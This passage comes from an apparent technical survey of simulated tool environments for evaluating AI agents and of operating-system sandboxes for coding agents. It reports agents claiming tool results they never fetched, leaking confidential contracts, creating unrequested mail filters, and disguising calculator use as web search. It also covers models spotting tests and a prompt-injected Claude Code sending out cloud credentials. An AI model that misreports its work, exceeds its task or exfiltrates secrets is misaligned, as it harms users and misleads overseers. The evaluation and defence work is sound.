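A language model can fill such gaps by writing a plausible result for any call. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan et al., 2023) introduced this method with ToolEmu, which was used to look for risky behaviour by agents across 36 toolkits, or groups of related tools, without building any of the tools. In a human check, 68.8% of the failures found counted as valid real-world failures. That is good enough for finding problems that a person will then review, but it is a weak basis for ranking two models by their number of failures, since the false alarms may not be spread evenly between them.

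Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation* documents a current version of the method. The developer writes a function with a name, a description and input types, and specifies the format of the result, but the body of the function never runs. For each call, the toolkit sends a language model the formats, the arguments, a description of the starting state and a log of earlier calls. The model then writes the result. Tools that act on the same environment can share one log, so reading `plan.md` after the edit should return the new date.

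The log's limited length is a weak point. By default, Strands keeps only the last 20 calls for each shared state. After 20 more calls, the edit is no longer in the log, but every prompt still includes the starting description with the 3 June date. The model may then restore the old date. Developers can raise the limit for long tests.

ADK handles state more explicitly. Its simulator first uses a model to look for dependencies between tools, such as when one tool creates an order number that another needs. It then stores the identifiers created during the session and returns a not-found error when the agent requests an order that doesn't exist. *PhGPO* gives its simulator the tool's description, the arguments, recent calls and the user's request. The request helps keep the results relevant, but it may also make them more convenient than real results, because the simulator can fit them to what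 the user hopes to find.

Emulation saves the most programming, but every tool call needs a second model call, and the results may vary from run to run. A stateful fake takes longer to build but is then fast, cheap to run and exactly repeatable. Claims that simulated tools are cheap and repeatable therefore apply best to canned responses and fakes.

### What testers can measure in a simulation

Because a fixture can record every action, a tester can compare what an agent reports with what it did. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, rescored 33,583 runs by 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. A program checked which tools the agent called, the arguments it used, the resulting state, and whether the right tool results supported the values in the answer. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without calling any tool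 in 0 to 42.5% of runs. Gurram attributes this largely to the harness, which accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same response.

Test results depend heavily on the scoring method. In another experiment, Gurram put one wrong but correctly formatted argument into an agent's first tool call and compared the run with a normal one on the same task. Across 1,085 pairs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, but a panel of language models judging the same pairs put the increase at only 2.5 points. A developer who builds a careful fixture but relies on a model to judge whether the final answer looks right loses much of the fixture's benefit.

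The benchmark by Li and colleagues shows how simulated tests can reveal harmful behavior by agents. They ran 7,224 trials with six models from early 2026 on 44 tasks, 24 of which tested safety. With full instructions, agents succeeded in 39 to 64% of trials on ordinary tasks and took harmful actions in 7 to 33% of safety trials. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shared confidential contracts and non-disclosure agreements in all ten runs in which it had instructions for the services. On a real Google Drive, each of those runs would have leaked the documents.

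In one of the less obvious failures, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent mail filters when asked for a one-time clean-up of a mailbox. A tester who read only the agent's final message could easily miss the filters, but comparing the database before and after the run shows all of them.

Starting every trial from the same state also lets testers find what causes an agent's behavior. Li and colleagues separately varied two sets of instructions, one on how to use each service and one with general rules for safe and thorough work. In Google's command-line harness, Flash-Lite took harmful actions in 48% of safety trials with only the service instructions and in 33% with both sets.

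These percentages are suited to comparing agents and testing safeguards, but they don't predict how often an agent would cause harm in ordinary office work. Li and colleagues designed the safety tasks to provoke violations and acknowledge that rates on natural tasks could differ.

### How closely the copies match the real services

A test result from a fake mailbox is informative only if the fake behaves like a real one. Suppose the fake returns the whole message after sending, but the real service returns only an identifier. An agent that reads the message text back from the response would pass the test but fail with the real service.

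Li and colleagues looked for such differences with conformance tests, which compare a fake with the service it copies. They captured 169 pairs of requests and responses from real accounts, then compared the fakes' responses with the captured ones at every level of nesting. They checked field names, value types, the form of empty lists and the side effects of changes. Finally, they wrote 328 automated tests to check that the structures matched.

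The comparison found 11 recurring kinds of bug, which the team fixed before the evaluation. In the most common kind, the fake returned a complete object after a change, while the real service returned only a few fields. In other cases, the fake returned an empty value for a field that the real service leaves out, or was built on wrong assumptions about how a change affects the stored data. The team also recorded 65 surprising behaviours of the real services, many of which would have been hard to anticipate from the documentation alone.

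The fakes are still incomplete. The Slack fake covers 45 of the real service's 83 methods, and none of the fakes imitates rate limits, delays or several users working at once. An agent that sends hundreds of requests in a minute may do well in the benchmark but get blocked by the real service. Canned errors and delays like those ADK offers can fill part of this gap. The tests show that the fakes are accurate in form, but Li and colleagues can't confirm that simpler fakes would have led to different scores.

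Even an accurate fake becomes outdated when the real service changes. Li and colleagues captured or refreshed their examples between 19 and 27 March 2026, within two weeks of the evaluation, and a single command repeats the capture and the comparison. Teams that rely on a fake for months should run such a command regularly, and should repeat the capture each time, because an outdated fake will still match old recordings.

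Wang and colleagues measured how much real recordings add. They started with valid calls written by people and had a language model derive invalid ones from them, such as calls with a missing field, an out-of-range number or contradictory options. They ran all of these on the real services and saved the responses. For each tool, a language model then wrote a Python program that reproduced the recorded behaviour and kept its state between calls, so the simulator can also handle requests that nobody recorded.

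They tested the simulators of 14 Lark tools on 50 real interactions, 25 that had succeeded and 25 that had failed. The simulators matched the real outcome in 94% of cases, compared with 58% for simulators built from the documentation alone. The documentation-only versions rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, often because they enforced rules that the model had made up, and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones.

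With only 50 interactions, the true match rate for the better simulators could plausibly be between about 84% and 98%. The test also covered only one application, and the researchers reconstructed the correct starting state before each interaction. This was a fair test of the tools' logic, but it leaves out errors that build up over a long session.

Such errors are a particular concern when a language model produces each result. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests the simulating model instead of the agent, cites earlier work in which models predicted the results of programs less accurately as the number of linked state changes grew. Moving a meeting is therefore hard to emulate if it changes a room booking, which in turn changes three people's calendars. The remedy is to keep the state outside the model. Wang and colleagues use a language model to write the simulator, but ordinary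 code then carries out the calls, so the room booking is still stored after 20 steps.

### Whether agents behave the same with real tools

The most direct evidence on this question comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, removes that model's last response and has a new model write another. Automated graders then count how often the new model misbehaves, which gives a forecast that OpenAI can compare with the actual rate after release.

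Coding agents are especially hard to test by replaying past runs, because a single response may involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, networks and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 runs that OpenAI employees had made with the company's coding agent, Codex, using GPT-5.4, and replayed them with the newer GPT-5.5. Another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

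To make the simulation realistic, they gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that it could return the same result for the same call and reproduce failures such as a dropped connection
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands that needed no network
- a searchable database of calls and results from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

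They then showed a GPT-5.4 discriminator pairs of runs with the same beginning, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The discriminator mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the simulator and the discriminator in turn over eight rounds, which makes the test harder to pass than one with a fixed discriminator. A stronger model might still spot differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

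This result supports simulation that is richer than a set of prepared responses. The simulator ran real commands on real code, so it needed its own isolation boundary, which a fixture doesn't provide. A team without stored repositories and past runs can't expect the same realism, and the 11.6% is probably a better guide to what a language model achieves with little context.

A simulation can look real to a discriminator and still change how a model behaves, so OpenAI also ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, with simulated tools in place of the real ones. The rates of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, were "just about, within error bars" of the real rates. This is the best available evidence that findings from simulated tools carry over to real ones, but it concerns one company's coding agent and a model whose real behaviour was already on record. It also compares overall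 rates, which can agree even when individual runs differ.

OpenAI has tested actual forecasts on a larger scale with ChatGPT conversations, most of which depend less on tools. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 7. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. But they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about before a release.

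The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting the action as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment rather than the prompts. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulated environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

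The researchers suspect that the main fault was a difference between their software for running the model and the production version, which they have since corrected. It is encouraging that engineers can fix such differences, but an unnoticed one in the test set-up could hide about 95% of the cases of a behaviour. Running the current model in the simulation and comparing the results with its known record is a good check before trusting a forecast for the next model.

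Replay also rarely captures rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and continues to use adversarial tests for these. Staged tasks like those of Li and colleagues complement replay well because testers can present an agent with a confidential contract and a persuasive stranger as often as they like. However, these tasks don't measure how often such situations occur in real life.

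### Whether models notice the simulation

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would inflate the results. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. In a set of tests for scheming, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated for alignment in 26.8% of cases, against 0.018% in real use.

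Most of the tasks were recognizable as tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Testers can address this by starting from real requests, as OpenAI does, and filling the simulated files and mailboxes with believable material. Wang and colleagues use real posts where they can and replace private details such as phone numbers. However, the detection rates come from replayed chats, and a model with simulated tools can find further clues in the results of its tool calls.

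Li and colleagues came across such a clue by accident. Their fake services displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled", and GPT-5.4, running in the OpenClaw harness, refused to continue because of it in 39 runs across 21 tasks. In OpenAI's Codex harness, the same model carried on despite the warning. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of harmful actions in OpenClaw, at 7%, and Li and colleagues attribute part of this to the refusals. The warning, which no real mail service would show, had made the model look safer than it was. It is easy to remove, but a tester has to read the transcripts to find it, because the database shows no harm whether an agent refuses to act or acts carefully. Li and colleagues therefore also report how often agents complete the safety tasks without a violation, counting refusals as failures.

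## The case for restricting programs on the host's own kernel

A coding agent has to change a real project and run its tests. The project is usually on the developer's machine, along with the compilers, package managers and settings that the tests need. Advocates of restricting programs on the host's own kernel want to leave all of this in place. The agent's commands run as ordinary processes with the developer's usual tools, and the kernel, which already checks each of their system calls, applies stricter rules to them.

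OpenAI took this approach with its coding agent, Codex. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why the company rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine. Windows Sandbox would have been a stronger barrier, but Codex has to work on the user's "actual checkout, tools, and environment", and a separate desktop would need its own set-up and a bridge to the host. Haugland (2026) gives similar reasons in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* for the choice made for Cursor, an AI code editor. On a Mac, containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines would have started too slowly and used too much memory.

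Access to the host's tools is a better argument for restricting programs on its own kernel than access to its files. A virtual machine can share a folder with its host, and Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork works on the user's files that way. But a Linux guest on a Mac can't run Apple's developer tools, and even on a Linux machine, someone has to install the project's tools again inside the guest.

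### What each Linux mechanism restricts

Linux has no single sandbox feature. It has several mechanisms that developers combine, because each restricts something different.

Namespaces restrict what a process can see. In a new mount namespace, a folder that isn't mounted doesn't exist for the process. A process-ID namespace hides the machine's other processes, and a new network namespace starts with no connection to the outside. But namespaces don't limit what a process does with what it can see. If the developer's home directory is mounted with write access, the agent can delete everything in it.

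Creating most namespaces normally requires root. User namespaces remove this requirement by letting an ordinary user act as root only within the new namespace. They also let ordinary users reach kernel code that only root could reach before, so some Linux distributions restrict them.

Control groups can cap the number of processes as well as memory and processor time. With a limit of 200 processes, a fork bomb stops growing and the developer's editor keeps working. Control groups don't restrict what a program can access, so they won't stop it from copying a private key, which takes almost no memory or processor time.

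Linux divides root's authority into separate powers called capabilities. One lets a process change network settings, for example, and another lets it load code into the kernel. A sandbox can drop the capabilities its programs don't need. A related setting, `no_new_privs`, stops a process and all its descendants from gaining powers by starting a privileged program such as `sudo`, and no process can turn it off. An unprivileged program must set `no_new_privs` before it can install a seccomp filter or apply Landlock rules. Neither measure protects the developer's own files, because a process running under her account needs no special powers to read them.

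A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at the start of each system call to determine whether the call may proceed. It can block calls that a coding agent never needs, such as those that load kernel modules. The filter receives the call's number and its raw arguments. When a program opens a file, the path argument is only the memory address where the path's text begins. The filter can't read the text at that address, so it can't distinguish a source file from a login key.

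Seccomp can pause a call and pass the decision to a supervisor, a separate trusted program. The supervisor can read the path from the paused program's memory and approve it, but the kernel reads that memory again before it opens the file, and another thread of that program may have changed the path in between. Because of this time-of-check to time-of-use race, the supervisor's check is not enough by itself.

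Landlock avoids the race because the kernel applies the rules to the file it has actually found. A process lists the directories it needs and what it may do in each. The kernel then refuses any other file operation that the rules cover, both for that process and for everything it starts. Ordinary users can apply Landlock without root or namespaces. It first covered only files, and later versions added TCP ports, signals and one kind of local connection between processes. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) notes that Landlock doesn't cover the network protocols UDP and ICMP. Landlock also restricts ports but not hosts, so a rule that allows connections to port 443, the standard port for secure websites, allows them to every server on the internet.

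### Bubblewrap and ordinary containers

Bubblewrap is a small open-source program, with the command name `bwrap`, that starts another program inside new namespaces. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gives about the simplest possible example:

`bwrap --ro-bind / / -- echo hello`

This command creates a mount namespace, puts the machine's real file system in it as read-only, and runs `echo hello` there. Without `--ro-bind / /`, the command would fail because the new file system would be empty. A bubblewrap sandbox therefore starts empty, and the harness adds what the agent needs. Bubblewrap can also install a seccomp filter, but the harness has to supply it.

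An ordinary container combines more of these mechanisms. Docker uses namespaces, control groups, a reduced set of capabilities and a default seccomp filter. The main practical difference is that a container runs from an image, a packaged file system with its own programs. Bubblewrap can let the agent use the compiler installed on the developer's machine, while a container normally uses the one in its image. This makes containers good for repeatable tests but less convenient for work on a project that already builds on the developer's machine.

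On a Mac, containers lose much of their speed advantage over virtual machines. The container sandboxes that Prasakis examined run inside a Linux virtual machine on macOS.

### One policy and three system calls

Suppose a developer called Ana has a web shop in `/home/ana/shop` and wants an agent to fix its shopping basket. A sensible policy lets the agent edit the project but makes the version-control and agent-configuration folders read-only. It also hides the rest of her home directory and closes the network except for a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards only approved requests. On Linux, the harness can set this up with bubblewrap, which applies mounts in the order given:

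| Step | What the harness does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mounts the system's program folders read-only | The agent can run Python and Git but can't alter them |
| 2 | Puts an empty folder at `/home/ana` | Ana's keys and browser data disappear from view |
| 3 | Mounts the real `/home/ana/shop` with write access | The agent can edit the project |
| 4 | Mounts `.git` and the agent's configuration folder again, read-only | The agent can read them but can't change them |
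| 5 | Creates a new network namespace | No direct connection leaves the sandbox |
| 6 | Mounts one Unix socket, a local connection point that looks like a file | Programs can reach the proxy through it |

The harness also sets `no_new_privs`, installs a seccomp filter against dangerous calls, and adds a control group for memory and processes.

The agent first saves its fix in `src/basket.py`, using the system call `openat` to open the file for writing. The seccomp filter allows `openat` for any path. The kernel looks up the path in the sandbox's own file system, finds the writable mount from step 3, and checks that Ana's account may write to the file. The account has permission, so the call succeeds and the real file changes.

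Next, a malicious package that the tests load tries to read Ana's login key in `/home/ana/.ssh`. This is another `openat` call, and it also passes the filter. But the lookup reaches the empty folder from step 2, which has no `.ssh`, so the kernel reports that the file doesn't exist. Ana's account has permission to read the key, but the lookup fails before the kernel checks that permission. With Landlock instead of the empty folder, the kernel would find the key and refuse access.

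The package then calls `connect` to reach a server on the internet. The filter allows this call too, because ordinary tools use it. The sandbox's network namespace has no route to the server, so the kernel returns "Network is unreachable". Legitimate downloads can go through the proxy, which forwards or refuses each request.

An attempt to write to `.git` would fail with "Read-only file system". The directory needs this protection because Git can run programs called hooks, for example whenever somebody makes a commit. If the agent wrote a hook there, Ana would run it outside the sandbox the next time she committed. Zed therefore doesn't even let its agent request write access to `.git`.

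The drawback is that the agent can't commit either, because a commit writes to the same folder. Cursor's rules on the Mac are narrower: of Git's files, they protect only the hooks and the configuration file. They also protect most of Cursor's own settings folder, but leave a few subfolders writable, including the one for rules that guide the agent. This lets the agent write such a rule when the user asks for one, but a hijacked agent could also leave instructions there for later sessions.

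Hiding the home directory also makes the sandbox harder to set up, because many developers install language tools and package caches there, and the harness has to mount each of those back. This is probably why several products let the agent read almost everything by default and restrict only writing and the network. The risk is that the agent can read credentials and send them out. In February 2026, a researcher on an internal security exercise at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a malicious prompt, and the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, only the environment could have stopped this, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of reach. Hiding the home directory prevents the agent from reading credentials stored there,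 even if the network restriction fails.

No version of the policy controls what happens to the project afterwards. The agent can write anything in `src`, and Ana will later run that code in her normal terminal with all her permissions. Zed lists this as a limit of its sandbox. Ana can reduce the risk by reading the changes first or running the tests in the sandbox too.

The policy also doesn't cover environment variables, the named settings that a program inherits from the one that started it. These often contain access keys, and mounts and network rules don't remove them, so the harness has to. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, removes variables whose names contain words such as "TOKEN" or "SECRET".

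### The same policy on macOS and Windows

The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt, which is built into the operating system. A harness writes a profile containing rules for files, network access and other operations, then uses `sandbox-exec` to start a command under that profile. The kernel enforces the profile on the command and any processes the command starts. Unlike Linux control groups, a Seatbelt profile doesn't cap memory or processor time.

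Seatbelt handles some file rules better than Linux does. A Seatbelt rule can contain a pattern, so one line can protect the `hooks` folder of every Git repository in a project. Cursor lets users list files the agent should ignore, and on macOS the kernel can check each access against that list as it happens. On Linux, Cursor has to find the ignored files before the command starts and cover each one with an inaccessible copy, which Haugland describes as the slowest part of its Linux sandbox.

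Apple deprecated `sandbox-exec` in 2016, but Cursor chose it because the supported alternative, App Sandbox, is for programs in the Mac App Store. With App Sandbox, Cursor would have had to sign every program the agent might run, including ones the agent had written, and these would then have inherited the trust that macOS gives to Cursor. Google's Chrome browser also uses Seatbelt, the system underlying `sandbox-exec`, so Apple is less likely to remove it suddenly.

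Windows was harder, and Wiesen reports that OpenAI rejected two of its built-in options, AppContainer and integrity levels, as well as Windows Sandbox. AppContainer isolates programs whose exact needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may start any shell, compiler or package manager. Integrity levels stop less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. To let Codex write to a project, OpenAI would have had to mark the project as low-trust, which would have let any other low-trust process on the machine write to it too.

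OpenAI instead built its own sandbox from Windows permissions. Each user and group in Windows has a security identifier (SID), and each file has a list of the SIDs that may use it. OpenAI creates an additional SID that belongs to no real person and gives it write access to the project, except for the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders. Codex starts commands with a write-restricted token, a form of identity that makes Windows check every write twice. The user account must have permission to write, and so must at least one SID on a short list that includes the new one. Commands can therefore write to the project but not to most of the user's other files, which fail the second check.

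The network restriction in OpenAI's first prototype was much weaker. It set environment variables that pointed programs to a nonexistent proxy, so tools that used the variables failed to connect. A program with its own network code could ignore them, and Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". The prototype lacked a rule that Windows itself enforced. Windows Firewall could provide one, but it couldn't target a process by its restricted token.

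The current version therefore runs commands under one of two new Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. An administrator has to approve this during set-up, and the new accounts can't read the user's files until the set-up program grants them access. Cursor and Zed avoid this by running their Linux sandboxes in WSL, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. That approach is less useful to developers whose tools are Windows programs.

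### Codex and Anthropic's sandbox-runtime

Codex applies these mechanisms by default. OpenAI's documentation describes three sandbox modes. In `read-only`, the agent can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write`, the usual mode for local work, it can also edit the project and run routine commands. The `danger-full-access` mode removes the restrictions on files and the network. A separate setting determines when Codex asks the user for permission, such as before the agent acts outside the sandbox.

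By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere but can write only in the workspace, and it has no internet access. The user can bring it closer to the policy for Ana's shop by adding rules that make chosen files unreadable.

In November 2025, Codex's Linux sandbox used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examined the source code of eleven agent harnesses, found that it used bubblewrap by July 2026. Codex mounts the file system read-only, adds the writable folders, and makes `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only again within those folders. It also creates separate user, process and network namespaces. Landlock remains only as a fallback for older set-ups.

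The change made Codex dependent on user namespaces. If the computer has no copy of bubblewrap, Codex uses a bundled one, which won't work where the distribution blocks user namespaces for ordinary users. OpenAI recommends installing the distribution's own bubblewrap package and also gives a command that lifts the block. The package is the better choice because the command weakens the computer's security by lifting the block for every program.

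Anthropic's sandbox-runtime is a separate open-source tool that can confine any program, using bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Claude Code uses the tool for shell commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both file and network restrictions. Without network restrictions, a hijacked agent could send out the login keys it had read. Without file restrictions, it could change files that let it escape the sandbox and reach the network.

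In sandbox-runtime, a program can read any path the user hasn't denied but can write only to paths the user has allowed, according to the documentation for a Python version of the tool on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Ana would have to list her private folders, and a key in a folder she forgot would stay readable. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a third-party guide, adds that the tool denies access to certain common escape paths whatever the user's settings. On Linux, network traffic can leave only through a Unix socket to a proxy outside the sandbox.

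The tool has had at least one serious fault. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that the tool didn't properly enforce the network restriction if the policy contained no allowed domains. A user who leaves that list empty would reasonably expect no network access, but the sandbox allowed it. Version 0.0.16 fixed this. The fault was in the code that translated the policy into kernel rules, not in the kernel mechanisms. Anthropic has noticed the same pattern in its own products, where established components such as seccomp have been dependable and the parts it built itself have failed.

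A similar problem arises if the sandbox can't start. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, a company can set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` so that Claude Code treats a missing sandbox as a hard failure, but this isn't the default. A harness that runs untrusted code should enable such a setting by default, because a developer who has stopped watching the agent may not notice a warning.

### Agents that ship no sandbox

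Barbaste and colleagues found that only some of the eleven systems restrict programs through the operating system. They read the published code of ten systems and a circulated copy of Claude Code's. They compared what each system includes but didn't test whether the sandboxes work.

| What the system provides | Systems |
|---|---|
| A sandbox built on the operating system's own restrictions | Codex, Gemini CLI, Claude Code (the user has to turn it on) |
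| A choice of containers or other environments | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes (no isolation when it runs locally) |
| No built-in sandbox | Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw |

Some agents have a built-in sandbox and others don't, partly because building one takes thousands of lines of code, with separate versions for each operating system. But a project's size alone doesn't explain whether it includes one. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, and neither includes operating-system isolation.

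Most systems without a sandbox check commands before they run. OpenCode parses shell commands and asks the user before running any that touch files outside the project. Hermes checks commands against 47 dangerous patterns and blocks a further twelve, such as erasing a disk, even if the user has switched off approvals. Mistral Vibe automatically approves simple read commands and asks about sensitive files, such as those that hold passwords.

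These checks catch many honest mistakes, but NVIDIA points out that a harness can inspect a command before it starts and can't observe what happens once the command starts another program. For example, `python test.py` looks harmless, but the script could delete a folder. The kernel can detect the deletion whichever program requests it. Zed has long supported rules on the text of commands, but considers it impossible for such rules to match the sandbox's restrictions.

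Pi's developers leave the sandbox out because they think a partial one inside the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi runs its tools with all the user's permissions, and the developers tell users so. Users who want isolation can add an extension, such as one that uses sandbox-runtime or a microVM. The developers are right that a weak barrier can make users careless, as OpenAI's first Windows prototype could have done. But their objection applies mainly to restrictions inside the agent's own process, and bubblewrap and Seatbelt enforce theirs in the kernel. Leaving isolation to extensions also leaves users who never install one unprotected.

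### Sandlock and the cost of starting a sandbox

Restricting a process on the kernel that is already running should be fast, because nothing has to boot. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock, an open-source sandbox for Linux, to be fast enough to wrap every command. It needs no root access, container image or control groups.

Sandlock passes rules it can settle before the command starts, such as which folders are writable, to Landlock or a seccomp filter, and the kernel enforces them alone. When a rule depends on what the program does, such as which server it contacts, the seccomp filter pauses the call and a supervisor decides.

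The supervisor has to guard against a value changing after it is checked but before it is used. For a network connection, it copies the destination address from the program's memory, checks the copy, and uses that copy to make the connection itself, so later changes to the original have no effect. To inspect the arguments of a program that is about to start, the supervisor freezes every process and thread that could alter them, and refuses the call if it can't. Landlock enforces the rules on file paths. Sandlock refuses to run on kernels older than Linux 6.12, because their versions of Landlock lack some of the rules it needs.

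Deciding at run time allows policies that a fixed list can't express. For example, installing packages needs network access, but running the tests afterwards often doesn't, so the harness can cut off the network as soon as the test program starts. Sandlock can also hold back all file changes until the command ends, so the harness can inspect them and then keep or discard them. This partly protects the project itself, which a sandbox with ordinary write access leaves exposed.

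In Wang and Zheng's own measurements, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, and the whole run took about 44 times as long in Docker as in Sandlock. At 30 commands a minute, Docker's overhead would take up about 8 seconds of each minute, and Sandlock's less than a fifth of a second. This assumes a new container for every command. A harness that keeps one container open for the whole job, as Inspect does for each test sample, starts it only once.

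Wang and Zheng also list start-up times of about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and similar tools and about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, a microVM, but they benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker. If those figures are right, slow start-up is a stronger argument against containers than against microVMs.

Once a program is running, the slowdown depends on how often the supervisor has to act. The database Redis ran at its normal speed in the sandbox, within measurement error, and at about 76% of that speed in Docker. But when the supervisor handled every message, a short exchange between two programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. That delay doesn't matter for a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. It could matter more for holding back file changes, because by default the supervisor acts whenever a program opens a file, and a large build opens thousands.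 The published benchmarks used simple fixed rules and don't measure this.

Sandlock's developers produced all the figures themselves, on one laptop-class machine. They also ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or start too many processes, and all ten gave the right result. These checks show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but none simulates a determined attacker.

Doing without control groups also makes Sandlock's memory limit less reliable. Sandlock adds up the memory a program requests through certain system calls, which misses some growth in memory use. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for buggy code but prefer control groups for code that tries to exhaust the machine's resources. Their threat model excludes kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM when hostile customers share a computer.

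### Fewer permission prompts

The companies that build these sandboxes value them partly because they let agents ask for permission less often. Without a sandbox, Claude Code asked before most commands, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who has approved a long run of harmless commands can easily miss a harmful one.

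A sandbox lets the harness run any action that stays inside the boundary without asking the user for permission. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. Cursor reports that its agents stop 40% less often with a sandbox, and that about a third of requests on supported systems use it. The 84% and 40% figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted prompts and Cursor counted interruptions, with different products and users. Neither company has published enough detail for outsiders to check its figure.

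Part of the benefit depends on the agent understanding the sandbox. In Cursor's tests, agents often repeated a blocked command unchanged. They recovered much better after Cursor rewrote the tool's results to name the restriction that had caused the failure and, in some cases, to recommend asking for permission. A sandbox adapter should therefore report that it blocked an operation, because an agent that sees only "No such file or directory" may spend a long time looking for a file that it isn't allowed to see.

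The figures measure convenience, and fewer prompts don't by themselves make an agent safer. The remaining prompts also matter more, because most are requests to leave the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the restrictions apply, and Anthropic acknowledges that a tired user or a persuasive prompt injection can get a command past this check. Codex can send requests to leave the sandbox to a second model for review, and refuses them if that model times out or returns a malformed answer. For people who can't judge shell commands, Anthropic advises a boundary that the user can't waive, and it built the first version of Claude Cowork to run entirely inside a virtual machine.

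## The case for giving agent code a separate kernel

Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp all rely on the host's kernel, which also serves the developer's other programs or, on a cloud server, other customers' software. A flaw in the kernel code that handles one permitted system call can give an attacker control of the whole machine, including the ability to turn off the sandbox's rules. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, describe a program sandboxed this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". Advocates of a separate kernel conclude that code from unknown sources should never make system calls to a kernel that anyone else depends on.

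A stricter system-call filter is of limited help, because an agent may install and run almost anything. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, report that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. They think rarely used calls probably contain more bugs, so blocking them reduces the risk, but each blocked call may also break a program. A sandbox with its own kernel can offer every call, because a flaw in that kernel doesn't by itself expose the host.

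Agache and colleagues describe this problem at Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Lambda service runs small programs, called functions, for many customers on shared machines. AWS first used virtual machines to separate customers and containers to separate each customer's functions. Because customers may upload any Linux program, AWS couldn't rely on a filter or a single language runtime. It built Firecracker to give every function its own kernel with overhead closer to that of a container.

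Coding agents often need Docker, which is another argument for a separate kernel. An agent in an ordinary container can usually build images only if the developer gives it access to the host's Docker service, which can start containers that read any file on the host. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes a product that avoids this by running a second Docker service inside a microVM. The university's team is still trialling the product and calls its guidance provisional.

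### One file read in gVisor

gVisor answers system calls with a second kernel, the Sentry, which runs on the host as an ordinary program. Its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel flaws, and rebuilt Linux's process management, file systems and network stack from scratch. The Sentry has to make some system calls to the host's kernel, and a seccomp filter limits which ones. A helper process called the Gofer, which runs outside the sandbox, controls which files the Sentry can reach.

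Suppose Ana's agent runs the tests for her web shop in gVisor, with the project folder mounted, and the test program reads `src/basket.py`:

1. Before the tests start, the Gofer opens the project folder and passes the Sentry a file descriptor, a handle that lets a process use something already open.
2. The test program calls `openat`. By default, gVisor uses seccomp to intercept the call and redirect it to the Sentry, so the host's kernel doesn't carry it out.
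3. The Sentry finds that the path lies in the project folder. It makes its own `openat` call to the host's kernel, starting from the folder's descriptor.
4. The test program calls `read`. The Sentry gets the file's contents from the host and copies them into the program's memory.

Other calls never involve the host. For example, when a program requests its process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its own table.

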